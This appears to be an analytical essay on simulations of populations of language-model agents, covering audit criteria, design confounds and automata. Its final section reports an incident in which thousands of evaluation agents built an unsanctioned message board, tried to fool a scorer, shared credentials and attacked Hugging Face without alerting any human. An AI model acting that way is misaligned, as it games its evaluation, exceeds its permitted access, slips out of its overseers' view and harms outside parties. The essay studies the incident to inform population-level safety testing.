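The social media simulator OASIS can fall into either of the first two classes, depending on its settings. Its Reddit-style ranking shows everyone the same popular posts, while its interest-based feed shows each community a different set. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) uses a feed in the third class. The feed scores all posts by popularity. Then, for each agent, it adds a separate random number to each score and shows the agent the top 20 posts.

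Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, combines several classes. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents had instructions to fetch the 25 newest posts, so those that looked at the same moment saw the same page. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site had about 17,900 topic communities. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that upvotes were far more concentrated than posts and that comments mostly ran in one direction. This resembles broadcasting more than conversation between contacts, so a shared-feed model is a reasonable start.

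Even a shared page of 25 posts can differ from the population average. If 60% of all posts favour one side, about 15% of random pages of 25 will show a majority for the other. Everyone who reads such a page gets the same wrong impression, so adding readers doesn't average out the error. The model has to include the random choice of posts as well as the average agent.

When agents deal only with their own contacts, such as a few other agents to which they pass tasks, a moderately large trial can be more useful than a model of the average agent, which may represent local contacts poorly. Wu and Xiao point out that if influence travels at most *r* steps per round, then after *T* rounds only agents within *rT* steps can have affected a given agent. On a ring with *r* = 1 and 50 rounds, a trial of about 100 agents is enough, and a million agents should show the same rate of cooperation. The argument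 doesn't hold if agents also read a public board or choose new contacts from the whole population. It also doesn't apply to unanimity, which becomes less likely in a larger population even if each neighbourhood behaves as before.

Some deployments need two models. In AgentTorch, a simulation of an epidemic, agents decide whether to stay at home based on citywide information, but infection spreads through personal contacts. Itkin found that a population average works for modelling the decisions but overestimates the peak of infections.

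Wu and Xiao's calculation is the better starting point for reputation, gossip and retaliation, because these mechanisms depend on information about a particular agent. An agent wouldn't learn from a shared feed of general news whether its current partner cheated someone yesterday, but it might learn this from a searchable public record if it consults one.

Both methods also require data on who is active. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) criticises two simulators that combine language models with a population average, because they are given the set of active participants at every step. They can forecast what those participants will say, but not how many will take part. An operator who wants to know whether a rumour will drive users off a platform or bring in many new accounts needs a separate model of participation.

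## How can an emergent result be told apart from a product of the experiment's design?

Reproducing a published result, as Itkin did with his surrogate economy, is little evidence of emergence if the program would have produced that result whatever the agents did. In a cellular automaton, anyone can check whether the outcome is written into the rules by reading the rule table. With language-model agents, the outcome may be written into the prompt, the names of the options, the surrounding program or the model's training texts.

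### Six criteria and 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is the largest check so far. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies, from 350 papers, that use language-model agents to simulate social behaviour. PIMMUR stands for the six criteria in the table. The last column leaves out studies with too little information for a verdict.

| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it |
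|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell from the instructions what the experiment tests | 37.7% |
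| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

At least 91.1% of the studies failed one or more criteria, and only 14 studies met all six. A high overall failure rate is expected with six criteria. If the criteria were independent, only about 4% of studies would meet all six at the rates in the table. The low rates in the last three rows are therefore more informative than the overall failure rate.

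To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases overall, and in 84% of cases for studies of strategic games and social dilemmas. Older models had scored 50.8% in a pilot review of 39 papers. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve, though the 65.2% and 50.8% figures come from different sets of studies.

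The same six models judged whether the prompts steered agents unnecessarily. On average they flagged 50.6% of prompts, and the auditors describe these prompts as constraints that fixed the outcome in advance. That figure is much less certain than the recognition rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% of prompts, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72%. The models' agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models also tended to object to assigned personality traits, which the reviewers considered legitimate. Only a rerun can show whether a prompt that could steer agents actually did.

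### Five experiments run again

The auditors reran five experiments. The first was a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues of whether agents fall for fake news through confirmation bias, as people do. Its prompt told the agents that humans often show this bias and that they should do the same. The auditors ran 30 GPT-3.5 Turbo agents for 20 rounds, giving a false story to two of them at the start. At the end, 56% of agents believed the story when the prompt included the instruction, compared with 33% when it didn't. The instruction therefore explains much of the result but not all of it, since a third of the agents still believed a story that only two had been given.

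The second experiment concerned the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance. A group of three is balanced if all are friends or if two friends share an enemy, and a later version also counts three mutual enemies. In 2024 Cisneros-Velarde told each agent who liked whom and asked it to update its own relationships, and the groups often became balanced. When the auditors replaced the list of relationships with a group conversation, gave the agents personalities and let them describe their feelings in their own words, balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

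The auditors attribute most of this fall to agents no longer recognising Heider's theory. But the new design also left out facts the agents needed. An agent that isn't told its two friends are enemies has no reason to drop either. Some agents noticed such a conflict and kept both friends anyway, which supports the auditors' explanation. A cleaner test would keep the list of relationships and disguise only the theory, for example by describing alliances between firms.

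Balance did not disappear either. The auditors began ten runs from each of the 64 possible patterns of liking and disliking. Only five of those patterns (8%) are balanced if both members of each pair must feel the same way about each other. The increase to 34.4% could come from a tendency towards balance or simply from the agents being friendly.

Two other results also weakened when the experiment's design changed. Messages passed along a chain of 15 agents lost their meaning faster when the prompt no longer included an instruction to be accurate. GPT-4o mini changed its answers less often when it learned its peers' choices from a discussion instead of a tally.

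The fifth result held after the auditors changed the experiment's design. De Marzo and colleagues had shown newcomers to a network how many friends each member had, and a few members became very well connected. The auditors hid these numbers and had each newcomer talk to every member before choosing friends. The network still developed a few well-connected members, so a finding isn't necessarily false because the original experiment failed a criterion.

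### Claims about people and claims about AI systems

The audit limits its principles to claims about human society and exempts studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves. De Marzo and colleagues' opinion groups, for instance, consist of identical agents without memory. Such groups would represent a town poorly, but a company may well deploy thousands of copies of one AI model, some of which may keep no memory between tasks.

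The other criteria also change meaning when the claim is about AI systems. Realism must be checked against records of deployed agents. An instruction that steers behaviour is acceptable if the deployed agents receive it too, but the result then holds only for agents with that instruction.

Researchers disagree more about whether a model's recognition of an experiment matters. In 2025 Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that language-model agents playing a naming game developed shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave the game's rules to 14 models. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and included the advice that a player should repeat a choice that has just succeeded. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published findings instead of forming a convention.

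In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that a model's ability to recognise a game doesn't show what drives its choices in it. Every model they asked assumed it faced a single opponent. In a population, however, different pairs first succeed with different words, so agents that always kept their first successful word would never reach general agreement. Small committed groups also overturned established conventions, and some populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned an agreed word even without a committed group.

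This reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a memorised script to a known outcome, but it doesn't rule out that their training data helped them work out how to play. That is a serious problem for a claim about people, because most people have never read about naming games. It matters much less for a claim about AI systems, since agents that coordinate because they have read about coordination still coordinate. Recognising the game would be a problem for a claim about AI systems if agents behave differently once they notice that they are in a test.

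### Agents with no relevant behaviour

A direct way to test whether a result depends on the agents is to replace them with ones that lack the behaviour in question. Itkin did this with the households in EconAgent, where output falls when unemployment rises (Okun's law). The published correlation was −0.918. When Itkin had every household decide whether to work by coin flip, the correlation was −0.998.

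The program calculates output almost directly from the number of people at work, so fewer workers mean less output, whatever their reasons for staying at home. Because this relation comes from the program's accounting, it can't be evidence that language models behave like real households.

The correlation between unemployment and inflation, which Itkin's surrogate reproduced, passes this test. The program has no direct link from employment to wages, and the correlation disappeared when he used households whose willingness to work did not rise with prices. He ran these tests on his own reconstruction of EconAgent, so the coin-flip figure doesn't come from the original code.

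Another test is to keep the agents the same and change their environment. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, language-model investors had produced extreme price changes as often as real markets do. Itkin fitted a simple formula to trading decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o and placed the resulting traders in a small market of his own. They produced few extreme changes when trades had a moderate effect on prices, but many when he made that effect stronger. How often extreme changes occurred therefore depended on a setting that the experimenter chose.

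Barrie and Törnberg point out that when two agents match in the naming game, the program itself discards every other word from their lists, which makes later matches more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues correctly reply that this rule is a standard part of the game. But agents with simple written rules also reach agreement under it, and theory predicts that committed minorities can tip populations of such agents too, so neither result reveals much about language models in particular. A more specific finding is that populations favoured some words over others, and that the strength and direction of this bias differed between models.

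### Labels and positions

Agents can appear to coordinate because they share a preference for a word or a position in a list. If two agents that have had no contact each pick the first of two options 90% of the time, they match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Shuffling the order separately for each agent reduces matches to 50%. Shuffling doesn't help if both agents prefer the word itself, so the experimenter has to change the words as well.

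In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents searched a grid for high payoffs and could learn from their neighbours. The agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. They had not yet learned anything from each other, so this agreement did not come from coordination, although that round alone could give that impression. Telling the agents to start at random positions raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice among eight networks changed it by less than 3 points. The shared start may also have hidden some of the network's effect, because the agents spent the first rounds spreading out.

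In the main experiment of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the options were always called A and B, in that order, and A was the cooperative move in all four games. A model that merely prefers A would therefore look cooperative in every game. The paper lists this as an unresolved question. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) avoids the problem by drawing one of six pairs of neutral letters, such as J and F, for each trial and shuffling the order in every round.

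Another control is to record what agents choose before they have any history. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, agents start with an empty memory, so their first choices show the model's own preference. If a population settles on the option its members tended to choose first, shared preference may be enough to explain the outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a collective bias even among agents that showed no preference when tested alone, so individual preference can't explain that bias.

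How a program handles unreadable answers can also create a false preference. In the comparison of people and models on networks, the program recorded repeated failures to answer as cooperation. *ODD+LLM* (2026), which sets out how to specify such simulations so that others can repeat them, instead treats an unreadable answer as a failure and resends the same prompt up to three times.

### Automata whose cells are language models

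A cellular automaton that uses a language model to update its cells can be checked against a rule whose outcome is known. In Utimula (2026), *LOGOS-CA*, each cell contains a written description of its state. A language model reads this description and those of the eight neighbouring cells, then writes the cell's next description. Utimula tested this with a forest fire on an 11-by-11 grid, where a tree catches fire if any neighbour is burning and a burning cell turns to ash.

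GPT-4o and GPT-5 reproduced the ordinary simulation exactly, but GPT-5-mini made occasional errors. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano failed at the first step. GPT-4o-mini had turned a corner tree to ash by step 2, although the fire could not reach it before step 5. Utimula suggests that better prompts or less random output might have helped.

He then gave the cells a much freer task with no correct answer. GPT-5-mini's grids mostly settled within about 20 steps, while GPT-5-nano's kept changing. Some of that activity may come from errors rather than richer behaviour, because GPT-5-nano had also failed to follow the simple fire rule.

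*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes building populations from identical small language models with limited memory, and varying only their number, connections and way of communicating. Even if the models follow instructions reliably, each can solve problems alone, so a group's success may come from its members' individual ability rather than their interaction. Classical automata don't have this problem because a single cell can't solve anything alone.

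In one of Ferreira's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 47% of arithmetic problems on its own, while a vote among many copies solved 63%. The copies did not communicate. The vote did better because wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so the correct answer could win with less than half the votes.

Votes from copies of one model add less than their number suggests, because the copies tend to fail on the same problems. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, *N* copies are worth about

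*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. Ferreira measured a *ρ* of 0.58 on one set of problems. Sixteen copies are then worth about 1.6 independent voters, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.7. The formula treats all wrong answers as the same, so it underestimates voting when errors are scattered.

The fair baseline for a group that communicates is a vote among independent copies using the same amount of computation. Ferreira compared such a vote with debate, a shared message board and a chain of revisions. The vote solved 52% of 60 problems, and each form of communication solved 50%. Communication could still have a modest benefit, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from 10 points worse to 7 points better. The result comes from one small model and one type of problem.

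Ferreira also proposes a stricter test, in which the clues to a problem don't all fit in any single cell's memory. Voting can't help there, so success would have to come from communication. Neither of his two models passed the test reliably. They could relay single facts but failed to keep track of several when they had to combine them over multiple rounds.

### A checklist for a new paper

The first four steps need only the paper and its prompts. The last three may need a new run.

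1. Decide whether the claim is about people or about AI systems, and check that the agents and the comparison data fit it.
2. Read the full prompt and look for any sentence that describes the reported result. If there is one, look for a run without it.
3. Check whether the names and order of the options varied, and what the program did with unreadable answers.
4. If the paper compares group sizes, check that the measure and the wording stayed comparable, since Wu and Xiao found that adding a percentage to a count can create an effect of size.
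5. Replace the agents with ones that choose at random, and see whether the result remains.
6. Let the same agents act without contact, at equal cost, and compare their combined answers with the group's.
7. If the scenario is well known, disguise it without removing any information that the agents need.

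## What do real deployments of AI agents contain that these models leave out?

A result that passes all these checks still describes only the population in the experiment. In most of the models in earlier sections, independent units copy successful neighbours or follow a majority. They choose from a short list of actions, their neighbours and rules never change, and nobody outside can stop them. None of these assumptions held in an incident in July 2026.

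### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit known software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research later examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, which one of them started on July 8. By July 13 they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

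Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report says that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked.

The board had 53 contributors after three hours and 76 after six. Many more arrived on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI launched further sets of agents. Early on July 11, one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

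### Could a threshold or conformity model have predicted the attack?

The jump looks like one of Granovetter's threshold cascades, and one agent's reasoning supports this: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But news of a success could have produced the same jump without any conformity. This would happen if, for example, 20% of agents were willing to attack before anyone had shown that an attack could work, and 90% were willing afterwards, whatever the others did.

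Suppose instead that agents follow De Marzo and colleagues' S-shaped curve, with a conformity strength of 1.5 and a bias towards joining of 0.137. A large group can stay at about 19% participation. If the news raises the bias only to 0.15, that resting point disappears and participation climbs to about 96%.

Under these explanations, if the attack stops working, participation falls back to 20% without conformity but stays high with it, even if the bias returns to 0.137. The incident didn't cleanly test which is right, because a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day later.

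The agents' stated reasons suggest that they joined more because of the news than to conform. METR had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
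| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

This evidence is suggestive at best. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent may be influenced by a majority without mentioning it.

To fit a threshold model, we would need to know how many others each agent believed were taking part when it joined or declined. The published record includes a chart of when agents found the board, first wrote on it and first joined the attack, but the investigators had to reconstruct most of the times. The record also covers only agents that used the board at some point, so we can't tell from it how the others would have responded. Even the participation rate depends on which agents are counted, since the 700 attackers were 58% of all the agents that used the board, but METR counted 533 agents as active there at the time, and over 90% of those joined.

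Fitting a conformity model would require an experiment that varies the level of participation agents see and keeps everything else the same. METR couldn't run one on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model and said it was no longer available even to its own researchers. The published record therefore contains no estimate of conformity strength or bias for this population.

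### Copies of one model

Predictions that rely on individual errors cancelling out fail when agents share a mistake, as copies of one model can. Here a mistaken belief shaped the whole project. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, the agents concluded that a scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it. The agents also spread the belief through the board, so we can't tell from the record how many would have reached it on their own.

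Shared habits can also look like imitation. Agents on the board began setting up personal mailboxes, and METR believes that two of them had the idea separately, about five hours apart. Counting every new mailbox as copying would overestimate the agents' influence on one another.

Results about groups of identical agents apply best to real deployments, since De Marzo and colleagues' experiments also used copies. Threshold models still have some use too, because copies in different situations can have different thresholds. Agents with little budget left, or with little hope of passing, were easier to recruit for risky experiments.

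### Instructions and training in place of copied payoffs

Players on Nowak and May's grid copy the highest scorer nearby, but agents on the board had no scores to compare, since each was shut down after submitting its answer. They relied on shared findings and on assignments from one another. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

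Some agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. A population that copied its highest scorers would soon lose this behaviour. The payoff thresholds and shares of cooperators in the grid models therefore don't apply to such agents.

Training still selects behaviour by payoff, but it changes every copy of a model at once instead of spreading behaviour from neighbour to neighbour. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. In rare cases, agents in training also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and the training reinforced this. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

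The usual measures of cooperation would also count the attack as a success, because they include only the players' payoffs and the harm fell on a company outside the group. The agents helped each other freely, and METR noticed no free-riding of the kind that ruins shared funds.

### Actions that nobody listed

A modeller has to name the possible actions before running a simulation. Nobody gave the ExploitGym agents the option of attacking Hugging Face, and they came up with it days after the tests began. They also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this.

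These conventions sometimes restrained the group. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Agents rarely refused to join the attack itself, though METR describes one that judged it malicious and stayed out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

A model with a fixed set of actions can't predict which new actions agents will find, but it can describe how an action spreads once it exists. From the morning of July 11, for example, agents on the board faced something close to a choice between joining and not joining.

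### Self-chosen contacts and hubs

Every agent that found the board could read the same messages, so no agent had a fixed set of neighbours. Results that depend on the number of neighbours, *k*, such as the rule that benefit over cost must exceed *k*, have no clear meaning there. A mean-field model is a better starting point, although it would miss the influence of the coordinators. The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on July 12, and activity then fell. But so many other agents stopped at the same time that the fall doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

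*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It analyses 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments from January to March 2026 on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. No one replied to 93.5% of the posts. Lu and colleagues argue that a few hubs dominate discussions, while most other participants comment without responding to one another. They conclude that this pattern, rather than any limit of the individual models, prevents collective behaviour.

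The paper compares Moltbook with five human networks. The first column of figures below is a Gini coefficient for participation, which is 0 if everyone takes part equally and approaches 1 if a few members account for nearly all the activity. The second measures how equally members take part within each group, with 1 for complete equality. The last column is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Network | Inequality between members | Equality within groups | Groups per member |
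|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 0.863 | 0.413 | 20.6 |
| Conference, face to face | 0.371 | 0.691 | 41.9 |
| Company email | 0.727 | – | 7.3 |
| Scientific co-authors | 0.285 | 0.552 | 3.0 |
| Reddit | 0.205 | 0.524 | 1.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.100 | 0.581 | 1.1 |

Moltbook is the most unequal network in the table, but the contrast with Reddit is misleading because the average Reddit user in the sample appears in only 1.4 discussions. If every user appears at least once, Reddit's Gini coefficient can't exceed 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.3, however unequal Reddit really is. For equality within groups, Lu and colleagues mainly compare Moltbook with the face-to-face conference, which scores 0.28 higher. Reddit is a more natural comparison for an online forum, and it scores only 0.11 higher than Moltbook.

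Suspected puppet accounts may explain part of the pattern. Lu and colleagues flagged 66.1% of the agents for at least one sign of coordination, such as duplicated content. Without the flagged accounts, inequality fell from 0.863 to 0.781, which is still high. An earlier study of Moltbook also found that comments mostly ran in one direction. Together, these findings are reasonably good evidence that hubs dominate Moltbook.

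The evidence that hubs *prevent* collective behaviour is much weaker. Lu and colleagues simulated agents with written rules that could adopt a norm in pairs or in groups, but none of the simulated networks had a hub. When 5% of agents held the norm at the start, it reached about 91% of the population through pairs but less than 2% through groups of three. To spread, the norm had to start with about 10% of agents in groups of three and about 15% in groups of five. Close-knit groups therefore made it harder for a small minority to spread a norm.

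They also tested 22 language models and found that the structural scores hardly depended on the model. The experimenters had decided who would talk to whom, which largely determined these scores. But the models behaved very differently. Under identical conditions, almost no GLM-5 agents adopted the norm, while nearly all GPT-5.4 agents did. A forecast for a platform like Moltbook therefore needs both the actual pattern of contacts and the measured behaviour of the models.

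### People and agents in the same group

Deployed agents also deal with people, who may follow a different rule. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and language-model agents describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, participants were randomly paired, wrote a description and then saw their partner's. Chen and colleagues measured consensus by the average similarity of the final descriptions.

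| Share of agents | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.695 | 0.751 | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.725 |

A few agents in a group slightly strengthened agreement, a larger minority disrupted it, and a large majority restored it around the agents' wording. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups used words such as "triangle" and "square". The agents' descriptions resembled one another before any contact. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted their partners' wording more than agents did.

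This fits the earlier models in which stubborn agents on different sides prevent consensus, but not a model in which everyone has the same conformity strength. When the agents made up one third of the group, instructing them to keep their own wording lowered consensus by a further 9.6%. Replacing them with a smaller model from the same family raised consensus from 0.534 to 0.725. The share at which agents disrupt a group may therefore depend on which AI model they use.

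The dip in the middle also needs replication. The 12.5% share consisted of three agents, which implies 24 participants, and the test statistics for the other mixed groups are consistent with the same number. The result for each share may therefore come from a single group, whose members influenced one another. Forty rounds may also have been too few for the more divided groups to agree.

### Changing rules and outside intervention

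In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, a group's only memory is its members' current opinions, so resetting those opinions would erase it. When OpenAI replaced the service hosting its agents' earlier message board on July 6, it erased the board. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea of a board more obvious to the research model, in which case erasing the messages would not have removed the habit of using one.

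A change of instructions can also have a large effect in the other direction. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software of its coding product. The rate could drop to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions used in research. The shape of a response curve may stay the same when the model or instructions change, but its values have to be measured again.

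Operators can also stop a population before it reaches the state that a model predicts. Claims that a group will stay locked for millions of updates, or never recover from a collapse, hold only if nobody intervenes. But operators have to intervene in time. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

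OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests only after an alert on July 19, eleven days after the new board appeared. The attack had drawn in most of the agents there within hours. A model's short-term predictions therefore matter when operators take days to respond. Stopping the agents may not be enough, because on July 19 agents running on a different AI model picked up material that earlier agents had left behind.

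### Testing whole populations

De Marzo and colleagues conclude from their locked groups that aligning each agent doesn't guarantee a safe population, and they call for tests of whole populations. The incident gives another reason for such tests. METR believes the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some of the agents' experiments required one agent to risk its own task while others recorded the result, so testing a single agent could not have revealed them.

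Tests of single agents would have been of some use. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board if they had harder tasks and more room to reason. Giving one agent an impossible task and watching whether it leaves its assigned limits could show the first step, but not how quickly hundreds of others follow.

Other researchers, including Mäs, as well as Roca and colleagues, doubt that simplified models transfer well to particular cases. They were writing about models of people and abstract players, but their objection applies at least as strongly to AI agents whose instructions and training can change within weeks.

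People also disagree about how far the incident generalises. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot. The outside investigation can't settle this, because its remit didn't include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives a longer official period, starting on June 26, but says that almost everything it read dated from July 7 or later.

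A population test runs the actual agents instead of replacing them with a formula, so someone who distrusts simplified models can still accept the case for testing populations. The models can help to design such a test. In a sealed environment, researchers could show agents a message board on which 10%, 50% or 90% of the others appear to be breaking the rules, with and without news that breaking them works. If the agents respond mainly to the news, a conformity model is the wrong model for them. If they respond mainly to the percentage, the test would show how their behaviour changes as it rises, which the record of July 2026 does not show.
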